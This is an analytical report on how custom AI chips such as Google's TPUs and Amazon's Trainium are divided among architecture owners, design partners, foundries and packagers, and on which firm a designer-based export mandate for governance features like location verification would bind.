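# Custom AI chips designed by several companies: who would answer for governance features

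## How a custom AI chip is made and what governance features are

A custom AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, built to one company's specification. Engineers also call it a custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). Nvidia, by contrast, designs chips such as the H100 for sale to buyers in general. Most customers for custom chips are hyperscalers, which are companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that run very large cloud data centres. Other firms manufacture the chips for them and usually share the design work, so several firms are involved in making a single chip.

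That division of labour complicates some proposals in US export policy. Lawmakers who worry about smuggling want advanced AI chips to carry features that reveal where they are. Congress might, for example, order "the designer" of every exported AI chip to add location verification, a way of checking remotely which country a chip is in. For the H100, the designer is plainly Nvidia. But a custom chip might involve three companies. A cloud company decides what the chip should do and writes the code for its arithmetic units. A second company supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip, draws up the layout and arranges the testing. A third makes the silicon from that layout. Location verification needs a secret key inside the chip and software that uses the key to answer queries. The cloud company controls the software, but the second company may well oversee the test line where the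 key is put in, so it is unclear which of them the order means by "the designer".

A designer-based mandate is a legal duty of this kind that falls on the chip's designer rather than its manufacturer. Whether it is clear which company must comply depends on how companies divide the work of making these chips.

### From specification to data centre

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into thirteen stages, from initial planning to volume production. The work starts with a specification of what the chip is for, how fast it should run, how much power and silicon it may use, and when it must be ready. Architects turn this into a block diagram of compute units, memories and the connections between them. For a custom AI chip, the customer normally handles this stage. The architecture owner is the company that decides what the chip does and specifies its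 compute units, memory and software interface. Reserving a protected area of the chip for secret keys is also cheapest at this stage.

Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves on each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers test that code against the specification, which Wong and colleagues estimate takes up to 70% of total project effort. Once they are satisfied, the team freezes the RTL, and any later change needs a formal change order and new checks. The customer usually writes the RTL for the parts that make its chip distinctive. A design partner, a firm hired to turn the customer's design into a manufacturable product, may write some of the rest.

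In most modern systems-on-chip, only 20–30% of the RTL is custom logic from the company's own engineers, according to Wong and colleagues, and the rest is licensed circuit blocks. Their figure covers chips in general, and an AI processor with many purpose-built arithmetic units could differ. Arm sells processor cores, Synopsys sells memory controllers and standard interfaces, and Broadcom provides its high-speed input and output circuits to customers who hire it for the rest of the chip. Smaller vendors sell cryptographic accelerators. A governance feature may therefore rely on circuits from a company that nobody would call the chip's designer.

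Physical design turns the RTL into a layout of transistors and wires. Software first translates the code into a list of logic gates, drawn from a library that usually comes from the foundry, the company that will make the chip. Engineers then place the gates, route the wires between them and check the layout against the foundry's rule manuals, which can exceed 1,000 pages. The result is one very large file of geometric shapes. Design partners often handle this stage. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC lists Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC) among independent firms that offer circuit blocks, layout work, wafer manufacture, assembly and testing.

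Tape-out is the step of sending the finished file to the foundry. After that, changing the hardware is slow and expensive, because the foundry prints each layer of the chip through a mask, and an advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars. Engineers can sometimes fix a small logic fault with only a few new masks, by using spare gates they placed across the layout in advance. Adding a new function takes more work. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that repeating the process once at the leading edge costs $50–100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months. If a mandate requires new circuits and arrives after tape-out, companies will in practice add them to the next chip, not the current one.

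The foundry then spends roughly two to four months making the wafers, the silicon discs that hold many copies of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) covers the leading custom programmes at Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and TSMC makes the wafers for all of them. US export rules call such a company a front-end fabricator. TSMC says it only manufactures its customers' products, and it directs anyone who wants to buy a chip to the company that owns the product. It has physical control of every chip for months but did not choose any of the chip's functions.

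Next, the foundry or an outside assembly and test company (an OSAT) packages the chip by mounting the bare silicon beside stacks of fast memory, connecting them and enclosing them together. Automatic testers then run thousands of patterns, which the physical-design team's software generated before tape-out, through each chip. The foundry or the OSAT typically runs the testers, on instructions from whoever placed the order. If part of a chip is faulty, the manufacturer can permanently disconnect that part and use the rest.

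Provisioning, which means writing a unique identity and secret keys into each chip, also usually happens during testing. The keys belong to the root of trust, the small part of a chip that protects them and checks that the first software to run is genuine. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains that Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and that at start-up the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature. For a custom chip, the customer, the design partner or the test house could do the provisioning. Several kinds of governance feature depend entirely on this step, but it is easy to overlook, and none of the thirteen stages in Wong and colleagues' account is devoted to it.

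Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. Programmers write it on emulators months before the first chips arrive and keep changing it afterwards, partly to work around hardware bugs. The architecture owner is the natural holder of the firmware, since its own software has to run on top. Finally, the chips go onto boards and into servers. A hyperscaler that installs custom chips in its own buildings is architecture owner, customer and operator at once, while Nvidia loses physical control of most of its chips on delivery, and this difference matters for enforcement.

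### Who pays for what, and who orders the wafers

Contracts divide these stages in three main ways, though real deals often mix them.

A customer can do nearly everything itself, an approach the industry calls customer-owned tooling. The customer holds the licences for the design software, does its own physical design, orders wafers from the foundry and hires companies to package and test the chips. This requires a large engineering staff and is fairly new among hyperscalers. Kundojjala and colleagues report that one hyperscaler, which they do not name, recently taped out its first AI chip made fully this way.

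A customer can also design the architecture and write the RTL code in-house, then hand the code to a design partner for physical design. Some customers hand over the design earlier, as little more than a specification, and others later, as a finished list of gates. The partner charges for non-recurring engineering (NRE), which the Taipei Times (2026) defines as the one-time cost to research, design, develop and test a new chip. If the partner's job ends at the layout, the customer orders the wafers.

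Under a turnkey contract, the partner also handles the work after tape-out. It orders the wafers, manages packaging and testing, and delivers finished chips at a price per chip, usually on top of the NRE fee. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, turnkey houses such as Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC also hold design-software licences on behalf of their hyperscaler clients.

| Arrangement | Physical design | Wafer order | What the customer pays |
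|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-owned tooling | Customer | Customer | Its own engineers and software; the foundry, packager and tester directly |
| RTL handed over for physical design | Design partner | Customer, if the partner's work ends at the layout | NRE fee to the partner; the manufacturers directly |
| Turnkey | Design partner | Design partner | NRE fee, then a price per finished chip |

The design partner GUC (2026) reported sales of NT$4.75 billion for December 2025, of which 74% was turnkey and 25% NRE. Turnkey work increases revenue but has thinner margins, presumably because much of the money passes through to the foundry. GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting Meeting Handbook* (2026) gives the larger turnkey share as the reason gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8% in one year.

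Manufacturing capacity goes to the company that places the orders. Tom's Hardware puts Broadcom's share of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity at about 15%, or some 150,000 wafers, and much of that must go into chips that the public knows by the names of Broadcom's customers. Alchip's chairman similarly told reporters in May 2026 that a close partnership with TSMC was vital to meeting one customer's demand for AI chips, according to the Taipei Times. An official who asks the foundry whose chip it is making may therefore get the design partner's name, even if the hyperscaler specified all of the chip's defining features.

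Design partners also do different jobs. Bajarin (2026), in *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, sorts Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip and GUC into five business models, with margins ranging from the teens for layout and turnkey work to the mid-50s for firms that handle compute, packaging and networking together. He expects hyperscalers to keep taking work in-house where that saves money or gives them more control. Partners can also change from one generation of a chip to the next. Alchip failed to win orders from a major customer in 2025 and its revenue fall that year was 39%, but it had won the customer back by the following May. If the design partner had been responsible for governance features, that responsibility would have moved with the contract.

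### What governance features are

A governance feature is a function in or around a chip that lets a third party verify or limit where or how the chip is used. The third party might be a government, a treaty inspector, or the company that sold the chip. Ansari catalogues twenty such mechanisms and rates their readiness, but his list is deliberately broad and includes export controls themselves and identity checks on cloud customers. Four examples cover most of what a chip company might have to build or support.

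Location verification usually relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers narrows the area. The key ties the reply to one chip, but if a smuggler could copy the key, a computer in an approved country could reply on the chip's behalf.

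Attestation uses the same kind of key. The chip signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware it is running, and an outsider checks the signature. Companies already sell this to cloud customers who want assurance that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent.

Usage reporting shows an outsider how much work a chip has done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists workload size and hours of operation as examples of what could be reported. The H100 has counters that track its arithmetic operations. Ansari considers them weak evidence against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia meant them for debugging. A cloud company's billing records give a rougher figure without any change to the chip.

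Limits on use go further and restrict what the chip can do. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip needs a periodically renewed licence and drops to 1% of its performance when the licence runs out. Such limits are the most contentious governance features, and the main US bill avoids them. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund advocating for that bill, cites a provision that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

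Which company can supply a governance feature, and how soon, depends largely on whether the feature needs new silicon, new firmware or only an audit. A limit that must withstand a hostile owner generally needs new silicon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, proposes a separate guarantee processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that manufacturers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip exists, but can fix some flaws in firmware.

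Location checks can require only firmware and a few dozen servers if the chip already has a sound root of trust. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on existing H100s, but how far that result carries over is less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's feasibility as high but allows two to four years for it. It also expresses doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and adds that new chips could be needed. An owner who can reinstall old firmware can remove any feature that a later update added. A firmware-only approach therefore works only on a chip whose design included the right circuits before tape-out.

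An audit needs neither, because inspectors visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the records. This is slow and laborious, but it is possible today for any chip from any maker. The Chip Security Act's term "chip security mechanism" is broad enough to include audits, since it covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. If a hyperscaler's custom chips never leave its own buildings, the hyperscaler, as operator, is best placed to give inspectors access, whoever designed the chips.

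## Who does what on Google's TPUs

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is Google's custom AI chip. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) traces it to 2013, when Google realised that using AI widely would force it to double its number of data centres. The TPU is now in its eighth generation, and the ninth and tenth are in development. Google has owned the architecture throughout. Broadcom was its only design partner for years, but Google has since added MediaTek and Marvell, and Intel is taking over some of the packaging.

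Little of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Broadcom and Marvell have each filed a short notice about their agreements with Google. MediaTek discusses its programme on earnings calls but refers only to a "major customer", which the trade press takes to be Google. Google presents the architecture of its chips at conferences. Almost everything else comes from analysts' estimates or from trade reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources. These accounts contradict each other about which partner worked on which chip in the current generation.

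### Broadcom's role, from the early TPUs to Ironwood

Little public information exists on the first six generations. Peddie, in *Ironwood chetyorka*, writes that Broadcom has been Google's partner since the programme began, but he doesn't break the early work down by stage. Even the manufacturing process of the sixth generation, Trillium, is uncertain. Patel and colleagues put it on TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, while TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Teams Up with MediaTek for 7th-Gen TPU* (2025) repeated a rumour that it was 3-nanometre.

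More is known about Ironwood, the seventh generation, which Google released in November 2025. According to Peddie, Google leads the core architecture and Broadcom turns Google's specifications into a design that TSMC can manufacture, which covers physical design and probably more. Peddie also calls Broadcom a co-developer of the core architecture, TrendForce's report says it co-develops the core chip, and Patel and colleagues call it the TPU's "co-designer". None of them explains how the two companies divide the RTL code, and this is the largest gap in the public account of Broadcom's work. Broadcom's engineers might write part of the logic for the arithmetic units, or they might only advise on what will fit and run fast enough.

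Broadcom's best-documented technical contribution is its SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser). A chip moves data internally on many slow parallel wires. SerDes circuits combine that data into a few very fast streams to send off the chip, and separate the streams that arrive. TPUs depend heavily on these circuits because Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips to work as one machine. Peddie reports that Broadcom supplies its own proprietary SerDes for the TPU. Google would need another supplier's SerDes, or its own, to do without Broadcom entirely.

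Broadcom also deals with TSMC. According to Peddie, Broadcom coordinates fabrication and oversees advanced packaging. Patel and colleagues write that Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and pays a hefty margin. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) describes the arrangement as turnkey, which would mean that Broadcom also orders the wafers. Counterpoint also writes that Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory inside the package, and charges Google a 15–20% markup on it. These are analysts' accounts, but they agree with each other and with Broadcom's description of its contract.

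Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US securities regulators dated 6 April, covers two agreements with Google. Under the first, a long-term agreement, Broadcom will "develop and supply" custom TPUs for Google's future generations. Under the second, it will supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* applies the 2031 date to the TPUs as well, but Broadcom's wording more naturally limits it to the rack components. The word "supply" supports the view that Broadcom's role is turnkey, since a firm that only drew layouts would have no chips to supply. Broadcom does not claim to be the only supplier, and it does not mention RTL, physical design or particular chips. It also discloses that Anthropic will get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom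 from 2027, so Broadcom's role extends to some of the TPU's outside users.

Broadcom is also hard to replace because of its place in TSMC's packaging queue. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, sets the processor and memory side by side on a shared piece of silicon, and capacity is scarce. *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密* (郑, 2026) reports that TrendForce's Gong Mingde expected Broadcom's share of that capacity to rise from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, mostly for TPUs. Tom's Hardware gives a lower figure of about 15%, and both are estimates.

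Broadcom has more than 70% of the custom AI accelerator market, according to The Next Web. In June 2026 it forecast AI chip revenue of $16 billion for the following quarter, over three times the figure a year earlier. It also kept its forecast of more than $100 billion for its 2027 financial year. The bank Mizuho estimates that Google and Anthropic together will account for $42 billion of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027.

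### MediaTek's role

In March 2025, TechNode's *Google partners with MediaTek for next gen TPU shifting orders from Broadcom* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that Google would develop the next TPU with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company known mainly for smartphone chips, with production at TSMC in 2026. None of the companies had commented. According to TrendForce's report, Google would lead the design, while MediaTek would handle the peripheral parts and the input-output module, which moves data between the main processor and the outside. The Chinese trade site Laoyaoba, citing insiders, added that MediaTek would also manage quality control and place the orders with TSMC. MediaTek therefore had a smaller role than Broadcom in design but a similar one in manufacturing. Google reportedly chose MediaTek for its close ties to TSMC and its lower price per chip, which Peddie puts at 20–30%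 below the alternatives.

Peddie and The Next Web both credit MediaTek with input-output work on Ironwood because these early reports called the chip the seventh-generation TPU. MediaTek's statements make that doubtful. Its chief executive, Rick Tsai, told investors on 30 October 2026 that shipments from its first data-centre AI accelerator programme had begun that September, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). Ironwood had been on the market for ten months by then. The 2025 reports more likely described a chip that Google later released as part of the eighth generation. MediaTek could still have contributed smaller parts to Ironwood, but no company has confirmed it.

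According to Counterpoint Research, Google now designs the compute die, the piece of silicon that holds the arithmetic units, and MediaTek provides a separate input-output die. The package joins the two. Google also buys the memory directly, which avoids Broadcom's markup. Counterpoint's David Wu considers this saving the main reason for the change, because memory makes up a growing share of the chip's cost. If he is right, Google reorganised the work mainly to save money, and also brought more of the design under its own control.

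It is less clear who turns Google's compute die into a finished layout. Citing unnamed sources, GMT8 Press' *"Double supplier" strategy formed* (2026) reports that MediaTek provides "backend design services" and explains the phrase as packaging. Chip engineers normally use "back-end design" to mean physical design, which includes layout. MediaTek may therefore lay out the whole chip, or only its own die.

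MediaTek expects $2.5 billion from the programme in the fourth quarter of 2026 and about $16 billion in 2027. Counterpoint Research estimates that about 400,000 of these chips will ship in 2026, which works out at roughly $6,000 of revenue per chip. Design fees alone would hardly reach that level, so MediaTek must be selling hardware. This fits Laoyaoba's report that MediaTek places orders with TSMC, but it doesn't show whether MediaTek or Google orders the wafers for the compute die.

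The programme has quickly become central to MediaTek. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*, reports company-wide third-quarter revenue of NT$168 billion ($5.17 billion). If fourth-quarter revenue grows by the full 32%, the accelerator programme will supply more than a third of it. MediaTek is targeting 15–20% of the custom AI accelerator market in 2027, and Counterpoint Research expects it to reach 26% of shipments in 2028, second only to Broadcom. A second customer, which MediaTek has not named, should start contributing revenue that year.

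### Which partner worked on which eighth-generation chip

Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026 as two chips. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, presents them as separate architectures, with TPU 8t for training AI models and TPU 8i for inference (running trained models). Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes Broadcom and MediaTek as silicon design partners for this generation.

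Most of the trade press assigns the training chip, the 8t, to Broadcom and the inference chip, the 8i, to MediaTek. Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* does so, giving the 8t the code name Sunfish and the 8i the code name Zebrafish. The Next Web reports the same division, as does heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026), though more cautiously. Counterpoint Research reports the reverse, with Zebrafish as the training chip and MediaTek as Google's partner on it. GMT8 Press' sources also put MediaTek on the 8t and Broadcom on the 8i.

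Google's hardware disclosures help to decide between them. A description that circulated around the launch gave Broadcom's Sunfish two compute dies and eight stacks of memory, and MediaTek's Zebrafish one compute die and six stacks. Doolpa's *Google Makes Ironwood TPU Generally Available and Splits TPU 8* (2026) repeats this description and follows the usual assignment, with Sunfish as the 8t. But ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers a talk in which Google's engineers showed the opposite, with the training chip (8t) as the smaller one with six stacks and the inference chip (8i) as the larger one with eight. The capacities listed by heise online match the talk, at 216 gigabytes for the 8t and 288 for the 8i, or 36 gigabytes per stack for each.

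If the circulated description matched the code names to the right hardware, Broadcom's chip is the 8i and MediaTek's is the 8t. The press may have assumed that the bigger chip was for training. This assignment of the chips is still an inference. Doolpa is a weak source, specifications can change before launch, and the same description put both chips in late 2027, whereas MediaTek was already shipping in September 2026. But the hardware fits the inference, and Counterpoint Research and GMT8 Press' sources support it, so the usual assignment of Broadcom to training and MediaTek to inference is probably wrong. An official who relied on press coverage could easily call the wrong partner about the 8t.

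Google's own engineers work on both chips in some detail. At Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, they said AI tools had helped them cut the 8t's power use and save silicon area on both chips. Such savings come from changes to circuits or layout, so Google does more than write a specification, whichever partner it uses.

The same talk showed that an input-output die can do some computing as well as pass data along. When many TPUs work on one task, they must often combine their partial results, in steps called collectives. On the 8i, a dedicated engine on the input-output die performs these steps, so the data doesn't have to travel to the compute die. Public sources don't establish whether Google or its partner wrote the RTL for that engine, so the company that supplies the "peripheral" part of a TPU may also be supplying some of its computing.

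Reports also differ on the manufacturing process. GMT8 Press' sources say the 8t uses TSMC's 3-nanometre technology with CoWoS packaging, while heise online and The Next Web give 2 nanometres for the generation. All of them agree that TSMC makes the compute dies.

### The ninth and tenth generations, and Intel's packaging

*MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek's second programme is due to enter mass production in the first quarter of 2028. The trade press identifies it as a TPU called Humufish, which most reports count as the ninth generation, though Counterpoint Research labels it v8e. *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish"* (Mujtaba) describes the same division of work already reported for the 8t, with Google responsible for the compute die and MediaTek for input-output and back-end work.

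Mujtaba also reports a second ninth-generation chip, Triggerfish, which puts a general-purpose processor and the AI compute die in one package. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* calls it MediaTek's first exclusive order for a core TPU variant. "Exclusive" could mean that MediaTek designs the compute logic or just that no other partner supplies the chip. TweakTown gives projected lifetime volumes of 4–5 million for Humufish and 1–2 million for Triggerfish.

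MediaTek's SerDes circuits appear to have helped it win this work. TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that MediaTek secured a major share of ninth-generation orders with circuits that run at 336 gigabits per second. MediaTek used to work on other parts of a design that depended on Broadcom's links, but it now competes with Broadcom on those links, which were the hardest part to replace. Broadcom presumably keeps some of the ninth generation, since its agreement covers future TPUs, but it has not said which chips.

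The packaging will change too. On 31 July 2026 Tsai confirmed that MediaTek is using EMIB-T, an Intel packaging technology, for its AI chip programme. CoWoS normally places a large sheet of silicon under all the dies, while EMIB-T embeds small silicon bridges in the package base only where neighbouring dies meet. A TPU packaged this way does not need a place in TSMC's crowded packaging queue. Tsai's statement is the firmest public evidence on who packages any coming TPU, but he was speaking of MediaTek's programme, and the link to Google comes from the press.

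The plan may still change. In April, Counterpoint Research described EMIB-T as still in qualification and warned that low yields, meaning too few working chips per batch, could delay MediaTek. By August, MediaTek considered yields very good, according to DIGITIMES's *英特爾EMIB良率達標 聯發科第2代ASIC產品2028準時量產* (2026). Rumours persisted, and Tsai and his finance chief addressed them again at the October investor conference. Nenni's *Could Google's Next TPU Shift Back to TSMC* discusses a possible return to CoWoS.

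A reported order to Intel for three million TPUs appears to be for packaging, according to TweakTown, though some headlines gave the impression that Intel would manufacture the chips outright. TSMC still makes the compute dies, which would then go to Intel before becoming finished chips. Intel would be the fourth company involved, and it would handle the silicon close to the stage where manufacturers usually write in secret keys.

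Only early reports are available for the tenth generation. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, describes a growing list of partners. TrendForce reports that MediaTek expects to have SerDes running at 400 gigabits per second or more in the second half of 2027, which would let it compete with Broadcom for the orders. TrendForce also cites analyst Jeff Pu, who considers a MediaTek project called Icefish the only officially confirmed tenth-generation TPU so far. AMD has also been mentioned as a possible partner, but 郑 treats its involvement as a rumour.

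### Marvell and Intel's other work

Marvell's involvement is better documented, though the description of the chips is still vague. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on 19 August, discloses a commercial agreement with Google, signed on 29 July, covering custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem". These include AI inference accelerators; controllers for storage, memory and network interfaces; and chips that do some processing close to the memory. The inference accelerators might themselves be TPUs, or separate chips that work beside them. Marvell calls its task "development" and does not break it into stages.

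Google also received a warrant to buy almost 59 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Most of it becomes usable in 240 steps, one for each $500 million of custom-chip revenue that Google brings Marvell by the end of Marvell's 2033 financial year. Completing all 240 steps would take $120 billion of revenue, but Google's purchases are discretionary, so that figure is a maximum rather than a committed order. It would average about $18 billion a year, far above current expectations. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026) gives Marvell's outlook for custom revenue in its 2029 financial year as just over $10 billion. Morningstar analyst William Kerwin told 郑 that Google was adding suppliers, not replacing Broadcom.

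The trade report *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) says that Marvell is designing a networking chip for a later TPU and that Intel will fabricate the chip on its 18A process. No filing confirms this. If the report is right, TSMC will still make the processors in a TPU system, but no longer all the silicon. Intel separately agreed in April to sell Google its Xeon processors and custom infrastructure chips. According to The Next Web, these sit around the TPUs, not inside them.

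The table shows each company's role at each stage for the TPUs and the chips that attach to them. **F** marks a company's filing or public statement, **T** a trade report and **A** an analyst's account or estimate. "Missing" means the company might well do the work but public evidence is lacking, and a dash means no source describes a role for it.

| Stage | Google | Broadcom | MediaTek | Marvell | TSMC | Intel |
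|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Leads on all TPUs (T) | Co-develops the core (T, A) | – | Missing | – | – |
| RTL for the compute die | 8t and Humufish (T, A); share on Broadcom's chips missing | Missing | Missing for Triggerfish | Missing | – | – |
| SerDes and input-output | Missing | Own SerDes (T) | Input-output die (T, A); own SerDes on the ninth generation (T) | Network interface controllers (F) | – | – |
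| Physical design | Missing | Yes (T) | Back-end work, extent unclear (T) | Missing | – | – |
| Memory purchase | On MediaTek's chips (A) | On its own turnkey chips (A) | – | Missing | – | – |
| Wafer orders | Missing | Yes (A); agreement to "supply" TPUs (F) | Yes (T); compute die missing | Missing | – | – |
| Wafer fabrication | – | – | – | – | All TPU compute dies (T) | Marvell's networking chip (T) |
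| Packaging | Missing | Oversees it (T) | Uses Intel for its AI chip programme (F) | Missing | CoWoS (T) | EMIB-T (F, from MediaTek) |
| Testing and writing in keys | Missing | Missing | Quality control (T); keys missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

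## Who does what on Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's chips

Amazon orders most of the wafers for Trainium3, its latest AI chip on the market, whereas Broadcom apparently orders the wafers for its share of Google's TPUs. Meta has publicly announced that it designs its chips with Broadcom. Microsoft develops its Maia chips in-house and has not publicly named a design partner, but trade reports credit GUC with the layout and production of one Maia chip.

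TSMC makes the chips for all three companies. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025) puts TSMC's share of wafers at close to 99% across the ten largest companies with custom AI chips. The three programmes differ in who does the work between specifying a chip and manufacturing it.

### Marvell, Alchip and GUC

Most reports say that three firms smaller than Broadcom do for Trainium and Maia what Broadcom does for Google's chips. Of the three, Marvell, an American company, is most like Broadcom because it also owns circuit designs that customers want in their chips. In June 2025 The Next Platform described Marvell's business as a bet on selling packaging and input-output technology to cloud companies that want to design their own processors. Marvell told investors that it was pursuing more than 50 new opportunities with over ten customers, according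 to Futurum Group's *Marvell Q2 FY 2026 Earnings*.

GUC is a Taiwanese design company in which TSMC owns a stake. TSMC's *Global UniChip Corp* lists GUC's services, from "spec-in" work through physical design and packaging to turnkey manufacturing. In a spec-in contract, the customer supplies little more than a specification, so GUC has to write or license most of the RTL. GUC also sells ready-made circuits that connect a processor to memory or to other dies. A report that GUC worked on a chip therefore reveals little about how much of the chip GUC designed.

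Alchip, also Taiwanese, offers similar layout, packaging and turnkey services and competes directly with the other two. Futurum Group attributes pressure on Marvell's margins to GUC and especially Alchip. TrendForce's *CSPs’ ASIC Push Sparks Competition Among IC Designers, Margins Under Pressure* cites industry sources who expect margins to keep shrinking as firms such as MediaTek enter the market, and competition to move beyond simple layout work. Because several firms can do the work, a hyperscaler can have them compete for each new generation of a chip, as Amazon has done.

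### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon designs its chips through Annapurna Labs, a company with Israeli origins that it bought in 2015. Annapurna works on Trainium at a laboratory in Austin, Texas (TRT World, *Amazon bets on Texas and custom Trainium chips to challenge Nvidia*, 2026). In *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, a 2026 article on Amazon's own website, Schultz writes that Amazon designs chips "from the ground up", with its hardware and software engineers working together from chip design to server deployment. He doesn't mention an outside design partner.

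Analysts describe a more divided process. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) is the fullest account of Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025. It reports that Annapurna designs the front end, which normally means the architecture and the RTL code. Alchip does the physical design and designs the package, which holds two compute dies and four stacks of memory. TSMC makes the dies on a 3-nanometre process.

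A third supplier, Synopsys, licenses the SerDes circuits to Annapurna. They follow PCIe, a common standard for connecting processors inside a server, and Trainium3 uses 144 PCIe lanes to exchange data with other Trainium chips. Unlike Broadcom, which supplies Google's links, Synopsys has no reported role in the layout, so Amazon can probably change design partner more easily than Google can.

Amazon also produced two versions of Trainium3, which differ mainly in who buys them from TSMC. Each has its own tape-out and mask set. Alchip owns the masks for one version, code-named Anita, and buys the chip components from TSMC. Annapurna owns the masks for the other, Mariana, and buys the components itself. According to Patel and colleagues, Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both but should earn less revenue from Mariana, which accounts for most of the volume.

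Anita is therefore close to a turnkey product, while for Mariana a partner draws the layout and the customer orders the wafers. If an official asked TSMC about two Trainium3 chips with the same functions, TSMC could name Alchip for one and Amazon for the other. This account comes from supply-chain analysts, not from either company, but the detail about separate mask sets is specific enough to deserve some weight.

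Sources describe Marvell's role on the previous generation, Trainium2, differently. Patel and colleagues write that Marvell "designed" it. TrendForce, before 2026, said Amazon co-developed it with Marvell, while Amazon's article doesn't mention Marvell. These accounts are compatible if Annapurna specified the chip and wrote its main logic while Marvell did the physical design. Marvell probably contributed some circuits too, since Patel and colleagues believe Trainium3 may have inherited a small amount of interface circuitry from Marvell.

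Even the layout work on Trainium2 involved more than one firm. Patel and colleagues report that development took too long and that Marvell struggled with the interposer, the layer that connects the dies and memory inside the package. Alchip helped deliver a workable one. Marvell and Alchip then competed for Trainium3. Marvell proposed moving the input-output circuits onto a separate die, but Alchip won with a design that kept them on the same die as the arithmetic units.

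Marvell lost that contest despite a long commercial relationship with Amazon. *Hyperscaler Custom Silicon Disclosures*, an anonymous compilation, lists a five-year agreement between the two companies from December 2024. A multiyear supply agreement evidently doesn't determine who will design the next processor. TrendForce also named Alchip as Amazon's partner on Trainium3, so the evidence for the change of partner comes from more than one analyst firm.

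Schultz mentions very large outside users of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than one million Trainium2 chips and has committed to using up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity. OpenAI has committed to two gigawatts from 2027, which it will use through Amazon's cloud. Using the chips would not in itself give OpenAI any part in designing or manufacturing them.

### Nvidia's chiplet in Trainium4

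Amazon previewed Trainium4 in December 2025, and Schultz confirmed in 2026 that it was in development. Patel and colleagues expect two versions with different links between chips. One would use UALink, a standard that several of Nvidia's competitors support, and the other would use NVLink, the fast connection that Nvidia developed so that its processors could work together as one large machine. They expect several design firms to be involved, with Alchip leading the physical design of both versions.

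Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies' processors use NVLink. According to NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4*, the programme includes a chiplet, a small die that a custom-chip designer can package beside its own silicon. Trainium's compute dies would pass data to this chiplet, which would send it on to Nvidia's switches. The switches can connect up to 72 processors in one group, at up to 3.6 terabytes per second per processor. They can also add up partial results as the data passes through, so some of the computing would happen on Nvidia's hardware.

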